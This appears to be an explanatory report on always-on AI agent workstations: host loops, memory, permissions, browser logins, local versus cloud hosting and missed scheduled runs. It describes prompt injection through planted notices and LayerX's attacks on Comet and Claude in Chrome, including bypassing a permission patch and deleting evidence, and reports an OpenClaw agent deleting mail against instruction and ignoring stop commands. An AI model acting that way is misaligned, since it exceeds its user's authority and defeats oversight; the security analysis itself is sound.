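# Always-on AI agent workstations: where the agent runs, what it keeps between tasks, and how people can oversee it

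## What an always-on agent workstation consists of

An AI agent workstation is the computer, browser, accounts, files and memory that an AI agent uses for one task and still has for the next. The agent is "always-on" if it also starts work on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person asking each time. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic had all announced such agents for ordinary customers. An agent like this might go through someone's email in the morning, fill in forms on websites, update a spreadsheet and, if its user allows it, send messages or pay for things.

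The agent consists of a large language model paired with a host application. The model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and images and outputs text, but it cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. The host application is a program that holds a set of tools (open a page, read a file, run a command) and runs them on request. The model outputs a request for a tool, the host application runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same loop in its developer documentation, with the steps repeating until the task is complete. If a program offers no suitable tool, the agent can fall back on computer use, in which the host application sends a picture of the screen and the model outputs a point to click or keys to press.

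*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an agent takes a task, calls its tools, delivers an answer and resets. This makes safety easier to reason about, because if the current instructions are clean and the current tool calls are authorised, nothing left over from an earlier task can compromise the result. An always-on agent keeps information between tasks, so it loses this guarantee, but its user no longer has to explain the job or sign in to the same websites every morning.

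### Mostly asleep

An always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, and Anthropic calls the name misleading in *Building always-on agents* (2026). When an event wakes the agent, it does the work, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. This cycle repeats indefinitely. A run is one stretch of work, from the event until the results are saved. The transcript, which Anthropic calls a session, is the stored record of the messages and tool calls.

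Cost explains much of this design. Agents often wait seconds or minutes for the model to respond, and hours or days for a person to approve something. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which rents out computing for agents, gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active one per cent of the time. On ordinary rented servers, they need 10,000 machines running around the clock; if they sleep between events, about 100 are active at any moment. Cloudflare sells hosting that lets agents sleep, so it has an interest in the comparison, but cost also affects the design of consumer products. Anthropic's agent Claude Duet checks a user's connected accounts only every few hours because checking nonstop would use up the customer's plan much faster, according to the company in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

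An agent that is mostly asleep depends on what it saved to remain the same agent from one day to the next. On Cloudflare's system, anything in the database survives sleep and restarts, while open connections, running countdowns and values held only in working memory do not. The model also retains nothing from the earlier run, so the host application has to supply the history as text. Cloudflare offers three ways to do this. The application can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but makes the model process everything again. It can save a short note before the agent sleeps, stating what the agent was waiting for and what to do when it arrives. Or it can keep a written plan with each step marked done or not done, so that the model can see, for example, that it is on step three of seven and that the result of step three has just come in. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust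 of these. All three rely on stored text and data, which a person with the right access can in principle read, edit or delete.

Definitions of "always-on" differ on how much initiative an agent needs. Ding and colleagues require only persistence, so a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks counts even if it works only when someone asks. Anthropic's definition requires both saved state and action without direct supervision. *Long-running Agents*, a blog post by an engineer, distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days from an agent whose identity and memory outlast any single task, but adds that real systems blur the two. The disputes over workstations mostly concern agents with both memory and initiative, because an agent that waits for its user still has someone at the keyboard when it acts.

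### The five parts around the loop

Anthropic lists five parts that turn the basic loop into an always-on agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is a durable list, usually a database table, of events that require work, such as a scheduled time or a signal from another program. Every source of events writes to this list, and a background program takes events from it, records their status and can discard duplicates. Letting each source call the agent directly would be simpler, but two events that arrive together could then start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

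Timers start an agent's tasks at scheduled times. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes a system in which a developer can set a task to run after a delay, on a given date, on a recurring pattern such as every day at eight, or at a fixed interval. The system stores these schedules in a database so that they survive a restart. A scheduled task can do anything that a message from the user can do, including sending email.

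Memory here means the notes, preferences and instructions that an agent saves in one task and reads in later ones. Developers have to add it. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026) that sessions on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service for other companies' agents, start blank by default and lose what they built up when they end. To keep information between sessions, a developer attaches a memory store, a set of text files for things such as user settings, project conventions and past mistakes. A scheduled process can reorganise those files, and the developer chooses whether a human has to confirm its changes first.

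Permissions determine which actions the agent may take without asking. Unattended work would be impossible without some standing permissions, which are approvals that a person gives once and that also cover later actions. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* reports that Duet shows the user exactly what it plans to do before it sends a message or makes a payment, and that it may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves. For other actions, a classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, determines whether Duet may proceed. Presumably the classifier handles most of what an agent does at night, since nobody is there to ask.

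Finished work reaches the user through the outbox. Software engineers have long used the word for a table in which a program records an outgoing message together with the work it reports, so that a crash cannot leave one saved without the other. The blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends the same technique for agents. The host application records each run, its input and its result in one database transaction. At the next trigger, it checks this record first and skips work it has already completed. After a crash, the database can undo its own entries but not an email that has already been sent.

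### How a browser stays signed in

To understand how an agent gets into a website that asks for a password, readers also need to know how the site recognises a returning visitor.

A browser's login state is the set of cookies and tokens that let websites treat it as already signed in. Each page request reaches a website separately, so without login state the user would have to enter a password for every page. Websites usually use a cookie, a short piece of text that the site sends to the browser after a successful sign-in and that the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie typically contains a long random code, which the site looks up to find the matching account. Other programs use tokens in much the same way, presenting these codes to each other in place of a password. Cookies and tokens may last only minutes at a bank but months at a shop.

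A browser keeps its cookies in a browser profile, a folder that also holds saved passwords, history and settings. One computer can have several profiles, each with its own cookies, so the same person can be signed in to a shop in one window and signed out in another. If the host application opens the user's everyday profile, the agent is signed in to whatever the user is signed in to, very likely including the webmail account that can be used to reset most other passwords. With a fresh profile, the agent has no access to the user's accounts until someone signs it in.

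The cookie carries no information about who or what is operating the browser. Shivam points out in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that most of the web grew up around a person who logs in and then acts. Providers have so far put more effort into hiding the credentials from the model. According to Anthropic's statements in CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*, for instance, Duet never directly sees a user's passwords or sign-in tokens. This guards against the agent leaking a password but doesn't limit what it does once inside the account, which still depends on permissions.

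### One run, from timer to report

Suppose a bakery buys its cardboard boxes from a wholesaler that posts prices on a customer portal. The bakery's manager tells her agent, once, to check the portal every weekday at eight and send her a note comparing the price with last week's.

At eight the timer fires and puts an event in the inbox. The background program marks the event as in progress, and the host application starts a run. It opens a new transcript, fills it with the manager's instruction, the relevant notes from memory and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model's first request is to open the portal. The host application launches the browser with a profile in which the manager signed in some weeks ago. The cookie is still valid, so the portal shows her account page instead of a sign-in form. A thousand boxes cost €438. The note in memory puts last week's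 price at €412, so the price has gone up by €26, or 6.3 per cent, and the model writes two lines reporting the increase.

The manager has given standing permission for messages to herself, so the report goes to the outbox and then to her phone. If the model had requested an order of boxes before the price rose further, the host application would have stopped to get her approval. Finally, the agent saves the new price with its date, the host application stores the transcript and marks the event as done, and the agent sleeps until the next morning.

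If the cookie expires, the portal shows its sign-in form, and the run ends with a request for help unless the profile also holds the password. If the computer crashes after the report has gone out but before the host application has marked the event as done, the program that reads the inbox finds unfinished work and starts again, so the manager receives two reports. A duplicate report is a nuisance, but if the task had been to place an order, she would have paid twice.

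Prompt injection is a more serious failure and can happen without any malfunction. It occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. The manager's request and the portal's contents both reach the model as text. Developers train models to tell them apart, but nothing in the text guarantees that they will. Someone who can post notices on the wholesaler's portal could write one instructing any visiting agent to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. If the agent copies the notice into its memory, the instruction will remain there even after the wholesaler removes it from the page.

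### What runs where

The bakery's agent could run on the office computer, but its model probably would not. Today's leading models run on their providers' servers, and a desktop agent sends them requests over the internet. Cloudflare warns that if the platform shuts the agent down while a model's response is arriving, the agent cannot resume the connection. With OpenAI's models, the agent can fetch the completed response later. With Anthropic's, it saves the partial text and asks the model to continue. Someone with a powerful enough computer can instead run a freely downloadable model at home. For everyone else, only the tools, files and browser are local, and whatever the agent reads on the desktop to do its work, including screenshots, goes to the model's provider.

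The rest of the agent can be split up as well. Anthropic first ran its Managed Agents with everything in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server, and when a container failed, the session was lost. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* describes the later arrangement, which separates the session log, the program that runs the loop and the environment that executes commands. If the environment fails, the loop registers a failed tool call and the system sets up a new environment. The log is also outside the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. When a conversation grows too long, the host application removes older messages from that window, and Anthropic notes that the application can recover them only if it stored them. A complete transcript may therefore contain more than the model could see when it acted, which matters to anyone trying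 to reconstruct why it did something.

Where an agent runs depends on the locations of the model, the host application, the browser with its login state, and the records. With a typical desktop agent, all of these except the model are on the user's computer, while with a cloud agent all four are on somebody else's machines.

### From OpenClaw to the cloud agents

The present wave of always-on agents began on people's own computers. On 24 November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published a free agent called Warelay. He renamed it several times, once after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, calls a model from an outside provider and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is more like a bookmark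 than an installation, but few projects get that many. Much of OpenClaw's appeal came from its broad access to email, calendars and other accounts, which security researchers objected to. In March Chinese authorities restricted its use on office computers in state enterprises and government agencies.

Anthropic took its own desktop agent in a similar direction. In early 2026, it added Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, to the Claude desktop application. In March, Cowork gained Dispatch, which lets users continue a conversation with the desktop agent from a phone. In *Anthropic Just Gave You 3 Tools That Work While You're Gone*, published on 28 March, Jones (2026) presented Dispatch, scheduled tasks and computer use as the first widely available, secure, always-on set of agent tools. The claim to be first seems inconsistent with OpenClaw, and the features were too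 new to call secure with confidence.

Within weeks, some of this work no longer needed the user's machine. On 14 April Anthropic released routines for Claude Code, its programming agent. A routine starts on a schedule or on a signal from another service and, as AI Central reports, runs to completion whether or not the developer's laptop is open. This is a cloud session, meaning work that runs on the provider's servers, independently of the user's computer. Anthropic now offers both arrangements. Lamis Mukta of Anthropic explained in Tom's Guide's *I built a Claude agent to manage my inbox* that Claude's scheduled tasks run in the cloud, whereas its loops, another way to repeat a prompt, need the laptop to be running, because a desktop agent stops when its host application does. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends the cloud for work that must run reliably without the user's machine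 and the desktop for work that needs local files.

In the autumn, the large companies launched products that run the agent in the cloud. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Meta had launched Muse shortly before, on a dedicated virtual machine, which is a complete computer imitated in software on a server. Shivam groups both with Google's Gemini Spark, which also keeps working when the user's device is off. Claude Duet followed in October as a preview with a waiting list. CBS News reports that it carries over the memory, skills and connected apps from the user's existing Claude account. OpenClaw had added shared cloud sessions in version 2.0 on 30 August.

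### Four positions and three questions

People who build, use and criticise these agents disagree about where the workstation should be and how much it should keep. Some want the agent on the user's own computer, among the user's files and signed-in accounts, where the owner can see it and switch it off. Others would also run it there, but in a separate workspace with its own browser profile and perhaps its own accounts. The makers of Dots, Muse and Duet have chosen to give the agent its own computer in the cloud. Critics of all three arrangements think lasting access is itself the mistake, and that an agent should begin each task with only the logins, memory and permissions that task requires. The bakery example raises three questions that test these positions. The first is whether the records can establish that the agent, and not the manager, visited the portal at eight under her name.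 The second is whether harm passes from one task to another, as it would if Monday's planted notice were still in the agent's memory on Friday. The third is whether a person can check or stop an agent that works unattended, as this one did while the manager was doing something else.

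## The case for running the agent on the user's own computer

Many people who build and use always-on agents think the agents should stay on their users' own computers, where OpenClaw started. This arrangement, in which only the model may run elsewhere, is usually called local-first.

An agent on the user's own computer can reach data that a cloud agent may not. Suppose the bakery's manager does her accounts in an old program that keeps its data on the office computer. A cloud agent reaches most of its user's data through connectors, which are links to services such as Slack or Google Drive, and nobody has written one for her program. An agent on the office computer can read the data file directly or, if that fails, operate the program through its screen. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* reported in March 2026 that Claude tries its connectors first and takes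 over the desktop only when it has no other way in. The same fallback works for internal sites, which a company serves only on its own network. *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to Dispatch, suggests jobs that include updating an Excel spreadsheet and finding something on an internal dashboard. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, which announced the extension to phones and the web, still called the desktop version "the full Cowork experience" because Claude can use the user's files and browser there.

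Another argument is that the owner can directly control the agent's memory. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the program keeps its jobs, their status and their run history in a database on the machine that hosts it. Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, stores its jobs in a file in the user's home folder and, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, loads lasting facts and preferences from two text files at the start of each job. An owner can read such files, back them up, move them to another computer or delete a bad entry without asking a provider.

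A desktop agent doesn't automatically have this advantage, though, because it depends on the software. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* states that Cowork tasks in the cloud can draw on what Claude remembers from earlier chats, while sessions on the user's own computer don't use memory. Dispatch does carry context from task to task, but within one long conversation that syncs between the desktop and the phone.

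Local-first users also like being able to change the model. OpenClaw lets its owner choose a model for each job and name substitutes in case the first is unavailable. If a provider raises its prices or withdraws a model, the owner edits a setting, and the schedules, notes and browser profile stay where they are. The substitute can be a downloadable model that runs on the same machine. As Jacobs points out in *The Mac Mini is no longer a niche product*, this avoids usage caps and charges per token (the small unit of text by which providers bill). However, a local model can take tens of gigabytes of memory.

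With a local model, the agent can also work on a document without sending it to a model provider. Some vendors overstate this privacy. BrowserOS, a browser with a built-in agent, promises that its scheduled tasks run on the user's machine and that "nothing is sent to external servers". That can be true only if the model is also local and the task itself doesn't send data elsewhere, and one of BrowserOS's example tasks posts a summary to Slack.

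Finally, an owner with physical access to the machine can stop the agent directly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It began wiping the inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that she told it twice to stop, without effect, and then ran to the small desktop computer it was running on and killed the processes. People who run agents locally can fairly cite this as an advantage, but some of the mail was already gone, so it is unclear whether shutting down the host is an adequate way to stop an agent.

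### Why the host application has to keep running

The drawback of a local agent is that it works only while its host application is running. Dispatch is a useful example because the user and the computer are in different places.

Suppose the manager is on a train and uses her phone to ask for last month's total from a spreadsheet on the office computer. Her message goes over the internet to Claude Desktop, which has to be open on that computer. The application starts a session, and the model requests the spreadsheet. The model runs on a server that can reach her disk only through the application, so the application checks whether she has given it access to that folder, reads the file and returns the contents. The answer then goes to her phone. If a step needs her approval, she gets a notification and the work pauses.

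According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent loop, file access, web requests and permission checks run directly on the office computer, and any code Claude writes runs in a virtual machine on the same computer. If the virtual machine fails to start, the agent can still read files and web pages. If the application isn't running, the agent can't do anything.

The browser and the timer are also local. Claude Desktop checks its schedule once a minute, but only while it is open. BrowserOS uses the browser's alarm system, which opens a hidden window at the set time, runs the agent in it and closes it when the task ends. OpenClaw's scheduler runs inside the Gateway, its host application. In all three programs, the host application, rather than the model, tracks the time. If that application is off when a task is due, the model receives no request and the provider's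 systems don't detect the missed task.

Sleeping and quitting stop the agent in different ways. When a computer goes to sleep, the operating system suspends its programs and keeps their contents in memory, so the host application can't read the clock, run a tool or receive the model's reply. When the computer wakes, the application continues where it left off, although its connection to the model has probably dropped. Hermes ends a job after ten minutes without activity, but on Macs and Linux machines it doesn't count time spent asleep.

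Quitting the program that runs an agent ends the process and leaves only what it had already written to disk. Open WebUI's *Keep it running*, a guide to a program that lets people use their own computer and its agents through a web browser, explains that closing the browser tab or losing the phone signal doesn't stop the agent, because it runs in the host program. If that program exits or the machine sleeps, the files and chats are safe but unfinished agent work stops.

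An agent whose loop runs in the cloud still needs the user's computer to be running when it uses something on that computer. A Cowork session on Anthropic's servers continues when the laptop closes, but it loses access to local files, the user's browser and computer use, all of which need Claude Desktop to be open and connected. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains that if the user picks a local folder for a scheduled task, a setting called "Require this computer" switches on, and the task runs only while the computer is awake and the application is open.

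### Powered, awake, signed in and open

A typical desktop agent runs only when the computer has power, the computer is awake, the user has signed in to the operating system, and the host application is open. The advice to "leave the computer on" is therefore incomplete. People easily confuse these conditions because a computer can meet any of the first three without running an agent.

A computer can keep running programs after its display switches off. A local task can also run while the screen is locked, though an agent that works by clicking could presumably click only on the lock screen. A closed laptop is normally asleep, even though it has power.

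The third condition tends to show up after a power cut. The office computer restarts at three in the morning and waits at its sign-in screen. It has power and is awake, but Claude Desktop opens in the manager's account, and she is at home in bed. (Signing in to the computer is separate from the login state in the browser profile. Her cookies are still on the disk, but no program is running that could use them.)

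In the fourth and simplest case, someone quits the application to free memory or install an update, forgets to reopen it, and the scheduled tasks stop running.

Even with all four in place, a run can stall if the model is remote and there is no internet connection, or if a permission prompt appears when nobody is there to answer it. Anthropic recommends starting each new local task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most of them. This gives the task standing permissions, which the user can review and revoke on the task's page. A few tools still ask every time, so a task that uses one of them stalls on every run.

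### What happens to a missed run

A program that runs tasks on a timer needs a rule for the runs it misses. When Anthropic's Claude Desktop starts or the computer wakes, the app checks whether each local task missed any runs in the last seven days. If a task did, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recently missed time and discards the older ones. A daily task that missed six days therefore runs once, and a monthly task that came due eight days before the laptop opened doesn't get a catch-up run.

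Suppose a task on the manager's laptop runs every day at 09:00. It reads the bakery's email and an orders spreadsheet on the laptop's disk, and summarises the orders from the past 24 hours. The task runs normally on Friday. The manager closes the lid at 18:30 that evening and opens it on Monday at 08:30, or at 10:15 if she has to deal with a delivery first.

| Scheduled run | Lid opened Monday 08:30 | Lid opened Monday 10:15 |
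|---|---|---|
| Saturday 09:00 | Discarded | Discarded |
| Sunday 09:00 | Starts Monday 08:30, 23½ hours late | Discarded |
| Monday 09:00 | Starts within a few minutes of 09:00 | Starts Monday 10:15, 1¼ hours late |
| Age of the local files at the first run | 62 hours | 63¾ hours |

If she opens the laptop early, she gets two summaries about half an hour apart, and if she opens it late, she gets one. But even if she opens it early, Monday's regular run won't start if Sunday's catch-up run is still stuck at a permission prompt at nine, because Desktop skips a run if the previous one is still in progress.

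She gets no summary of Saturday in either case. Friday's run covered the 24 hours up to 09:00 on Friday. A catch-up run at 08:30 on Monday covers only the previous 24 hours, so it misses everything from Friday 09:00 to Sunday 08:30, a gap of 47½ hours. If the catch-up run starts at 10:15 instead, the gap is 49¼ hours. For a bakery, the missing hours are probably the best part of the week's trade.

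The run also mixes information of different ages. The email is current because the agent fetches it on Monday, but the spreadsheet is as she left it on Friday evening, including any half-typed row. For programming work, where a half-finished edit can break the project, Desktop can give each run its own copy. If a colleague changed the spreadsheet on another computer over the weekend, the catch-up run may start before the laptop has downloaded the new version. Some cookies in the browser profile may also have expired.

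Anthropic warns that a task scheduled for 9 a.m. could run at 11 p.m., and suggests adding conditions to the prompt, such as telling the agent to skip the work after 5 p.m. and list what it missed. A user who wants order summaries would do better to ask for all orders since the last summary and have the agent save the time of each summary. Desktop notifies the user when a catch-up run starts, and its history lists each skipped run with the reason.

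Other programs handle missed tasks differently. BrowserOS runs a missed task as soon as the user reopens the browser. When OpenClaw's Gateway starts, it reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of running them immediately, so that they don't compete with reconnecting to the user's chat services.

Hermes has the most elaborate rule for missed jobs. A recurring job has a grace period of half the interval between runs, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours, so an hourly job gets 30 minutes and a daily job gets two hours. If the computer wakes at 10:00, a daily 09:00 job runs late. If it wakes at noon, the grace period has passed, and Hermes reduces any backlog to a single catch-up run or, if the owner has turned catch-up off, records a skip and the reason. One-time jobs get only two minutes, so if a laptop wakes at 15:05, Hermes permanently drops a one-time reminder set for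 15:00.

Hermes also moves a recurring job's next start time forward before the job begins, so a job that crashes halfway through doesn't run again at every restart. For a job that places orders, this avoids paying twice, but a crash may leave the order unplaced.

### Keeping the machine available

The cheapest remedy is a keep-awake setting. Claude Desktop has one that stops the computer from going to sleep when nobody is using it, but closing a laptop's lid still puts it to sleep. Open WebUI advises leaving the laptop plugged in and changing what the operating system does when the lid closes. The electricity costs little, since a machine that draws ten watts uses about 88 kilowatt-hours a year. A more serious problem is that a computer with its owner's accounts open stays on all night in an empty office. A laptop set up this way is also no longer very portable.

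Keeping the machine awake doesn't help if the host application crashes, so the owner can also install the application as a background service, a program that the operating system starts automatically and restarts after a failure. macOS, Windows and Linux can all do this, but how the service is set up matters for the third condition. In Open WebUI's instructions, the Mac and Windows versions of the service start when the user signs in, and only the Linux version includes a command that keeps it running with nobody signed in. Open WebUI recommends testing the setup by restarting the machine, leaving it untouched and connecting from a phone. With the Mac or Windows settings, this test should fail unless the computer signs its user in automatically, which would give access to anyone who can switch it on.

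A service that restarts itself also makes the agent harder to switch off. Under the Mac configuration, the system restarts the program if its owner kills the process. To stop the agent, the owner has to disable the service, and needs to learn how before an emergency.

The third remedy is a spare machine that stays on. OpenClaw's docs, written when the project was still called Clawdbot, recommend a dedicated host for "reliability and isolation". The host could be a rented server, a Mac mini or a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap single-board computer. According to the same docs, a shared laptop is fine for testing as long as the user expects pauses when it sleeps or updates.

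A spare machine doesn't have the owner's accounts program or half-finished spreadsheet on it. Access to those was the first argument for running the agent locally, and the owner now has to copy them over or connect the two computers. OpenClaw can connect them by making a laptop a "node", which gives a Gateway on another machine access to the laptop's screen, camera and commands, but only while the laptop is awake. Many buyers like the separation because they can decide what to put on the new machine, but that is an argument for a separate workspace rather than for running the agent on the computer they already use.

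### The run on small desktops

Many people have nevertheless bought a computer for their agent. For *The hottest Apple product right now isn't what you think*, Eadicicco (2026) interviewed several who chose the Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer sold without a screen or keyboard, which then started at $599. Matt Shumer, an investor, and his roommate each keep one in their kitchen. Roy Derks, a product manager at IBM, messages his agent from the office and has it research toys for his child. Clément Sauvage, an app developer, has three Mac minis, one of which coordinates the other two. Buyers were waiting 10 to 12 weeks for some versions of the computer.

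Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that customers were adopting the Mac mini and the larger Mac Studio for AI and agents faster than the company had expected, according to TechSpot's *The Mac Mini is sold out for "several months"*. He also said the mini could be in short supply for several months. Francisco Jeronimo of the research firm IDC attributed part of the shortage to people buying minis for OpenClaw, according to Jacobs.

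This evidence doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw. Apple doesn't publish sales of individual models. By one estimate, the mini made up only about 3 per cent of its US computer sales last year, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could cause a shortage. Eadicicco cites an estimate that shipments grew by double digits in 2025, but OpenClaw appeared only in the last weeks of that year and can't explain much of the growth. The versions with the most memory were the first to run short. This suggests that many buyers wanted to run the model at home, because a host application that calls a remote model needs far less memory. It could also reflect the general shortage of memory chips.

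*OpenAI Buys Thousands Of Mac Minis Triggering Shortages* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac minis and Mac Studios to train agents that operate computers. Apple released new models in late August, earlier in the year than usual, and *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand for Mac Mini and Mac Studio* (Charlton, 2026) reports that The Information attributed the timing to demand from businesses. The interviews are good evidence that people buy computers to run their agents on, but the shortage is much weaker evidence of how many people do.

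Users may not need a Mac. According to OpenClaw, they need one only for Mac-only tools, and the main example is Apple's iMessage service.

### Is an agent that sleeps unreliable or safer?

Critics of local-first say that an agent isn't really always on if it stops whenever somebody closes a laptop. Akamai, which markets cloud hosting to OpenClaw users, lists other interruptions, including sleep mode, programs killed by the system, dropped Wi-Fi, and owners wanting to use the computer themselves. At their launch in February 2026, scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Cowork ran only while the computer was awake and the application was open. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, called this an important limitation and hoped for a cloud version.

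On most plans, Anthropic has automatically moved scheduled Cowork tasks from people's computers to the cloud. Dispatch is closed to new users, and the newest version of the Claude application has no option to run a task locally, although Claude Code still offers local scheduled tasks. These changes are a fairly strong sign that Anthropic expects most customers to care more about reliability than about where the agent runs for routine work. A local-first developer would answer that they are also a reason for the computer's owner to control the host application as well as the hardware.

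The better reply to the objection is that the same dependence limits when the agent can act. If the manager's laptop is open nine hours a day, five days a week, the agent can act in 45 of the week's 168 hours. For the other 123, it can't send an email, delete a file or follow an instruction that someone has planted in a message. This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and nobody has to configure it or switch it on. It also means the agent runs when its owner is most likely to be nearby.

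Sleep gives only limited protection. A planted message that arrives on Friday night is still in the inbox on Monday, when the agent will read it during its catch-up run, so sleep delays the harm without preventing it. Even when the owner is using the laptop, they may not be watching the agent. BrowserOS runs its tasks in a window the user can't see, and Dispatch is meant for use when the user is somewhere else. An agent that can run commands directly on a Mac could also use the system's keep-awake command to keep working longer, though closing the lid would still put the machine to sleep.

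Every way of making a local agent more reliable gives up some of the protection that limited hours provide. A Mac mini that never sleeps, with a service that restarts itself and standing permission for most of its tools, can act in all 168 hours of the week, just like a cloud agent. So the manager can't claim both limited hours and reliable runs for the same machine. If she runs her agent on a laptop that she closes every evening, its hours are limited, but she has to accept missed runs. A mini in the kitchen will also send her nine o'clock summary on Saturday, but the remaining advantages of running the agent locally are then the software on the machine, the memory on its disk, the choice of model, and a plug she can pull when she is at home.

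## The case for a separate workspace on the same computer

Running an agent on a second computer keeps it away from its owner's accounts, but also from the programs and files that make a local agent useful. Some developers therefore keep the agent on the owner's computer and give it a separate browser or operating-system user account. Anthropic and Microsoft both offer software that works this way.

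People who favour this arrangement accept most of the local-first case. The bakery's manager would still have her accounts program and spreadsheet, and she could still unplug the computer. They object to putting the agent in her everyday browser because it holds all her logins, probably including those for her bank and webmail, and the agent needs only one to check the price of cardboard boxes. A separate workspace also lets her keep working while the agent runs. An agent that controls her own desktop through computer use moves the same pointer she does, so she can't do much until it finishes.

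### Three ways to share one machine

Claude in Chrome is an extension for the browser the user already has. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that it lets Claude click links, fill in forms and move between pages "using your existing logins". Claude can work on the tab in front of the user and, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, on any other tabs the user drags into Claude's tab group. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* adds that Claude keeps working when the user switches tabs, as long as Chrome is open.

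Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a full web browser with a built-in assistant. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that the assistant can shop, send email and manage calendars through the user's signed-in accounts, and that Comet comes preloaded on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phone.

In August 2026 Anthropic added a browser to the Claude Desktop application. Its announcement, *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, includes Anthropic's promise that the user's "own tabs and logins stay out of it". The browser opens in a panel beside the task, where the user can watch or ignore it. Like Cowork's other local tools, it works only while the application is open and online.

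Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an "agent workspace" that uses the operating system to separate the agent from the user. Each agent has its own Windows account and works in its own Windows session, much as if a second person had signed in to the same computer.

| | The person's signed-in browser (Claude in Chrome, Comet) | A separate browser on the same desktop (Cowork's built-in browser) | A separate Windows account (agent workspace) |
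|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Those of every site where the person is signed in | Those of sites where the person signs in there, or that the person imports | None of the person's at first |
| Passwords | The browser may fill in saved ones | None from the everyday browser | None from the everyday browser |
| Files | Those in signed-in services such as Google Drive | The same for sites signed in there, plus folders that the person has opened to Cowork | Six personal folders, with consent, plus folders open to every user |
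| Windows | Claude in Chrome: the current tab and its tab group. Comet: its open tabs | The browser panel | The agent's own desktop, with a limited view of the person's |
| Can the person work at the same time? | Yes, in other tabs | Yes, in any program | Yes, on the person's own desktop |

These are upper limits, because in both of Anthropic's arrangements Claude asks before it first acts on a site, Anthropic blocks some high-risk sites, and automated checks compare each action with the user's request. The limits in the middle column apply only to the browser, so if the user lets Cowork control the desktop through computer use, the agent can work in other windows too.

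### What an attacker gains from a signed-in browser

The best evidence against putting an agent in the everyday browser comes from the security company LayerX. In October 2025 it showed that an attacker could hide a prompt in a web address and make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser send out data from connected services, with no sign visible to the user. According to AI Central, Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact.

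LayerX disclosed a flaw in Claude in Chrome on 7 May 2026. The extension accepted instructions from any script running on the claude.ai website, without checking whether the script came from Anthropic or from another extension. LayerX built an extension that requested no permissions and used it to make Claude find a file labelled "Top Secret" in Google Drive, share it with an outside address, summarise private Gmail messages and delete the evidence. The day before the disclosure, Anthropic had released a patch that added permission prompts, but LayerX bypassed it within three hours by forcing Claude in Chrome into a mode that acts without asking. LayerX sells browser security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its demonstration is specific enough to take seriously.

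Moving to a separate browser would probably have blocked this route, since the hostile extension sits in the user's Chrome and the agent would be working in another program. It wouldn't prevent prompt injection. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions on a web page can redirect Claude in the built-in browser too, and that its safeguards reduce the risk without removing it. But a separate browser can limit what an attacker gets. If the manager has signed the agent in only to the wholesaler's portal, an attacker who plants a notice there can get the agent to misuse her wholesale account, but not to open her Gmail through that browser.

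Connectors can undo this benefit, because Cowork sessions can also use the services that the user has linked to Claude. If the manager has linked her Google Drive, the agent can reach her files there whichever browser it uses. A clean browser profile therefore protects only the accounts that she hasn't given the agent access to in some other way.

### How a login gets into a separate browser

A new browser profile has no logins, so the person has to supply them, for example by signing in to each site by hand in the agent's browser. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* notes that ChatGPT's browser keeps sign-in separate from the model's activity and checks for signs that the sign-in page is a phishing page, a fake that collects passwords.

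The quicker way is to copy logins from a browser where the person is already signed in. When Cowork's browser first opens, it offers to import cookies. The user picks a browser, selects sites from a list and confirms. Cowork then copies those sites' cookies into its own profile, so the user can open them without entering a password. On Macs and Linux machines it can import from Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium and Firefox, but on Windows only from Firefox, probably because Chrome on Windows encrypts its cookies in a way that makes them hard for other programs to read.

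The browser's default settings for importing logins have changed since the launch. In the August version of Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, banking, email and single sign-on sites "stay unchecked by default". Digital Trends reported the same exclusions at the time. In the current version, every site on the list starts selected. Cowork labels the banking, email and sign-in sites and puts them at the top, but the user has to deselect them to keep their logins from being imported.

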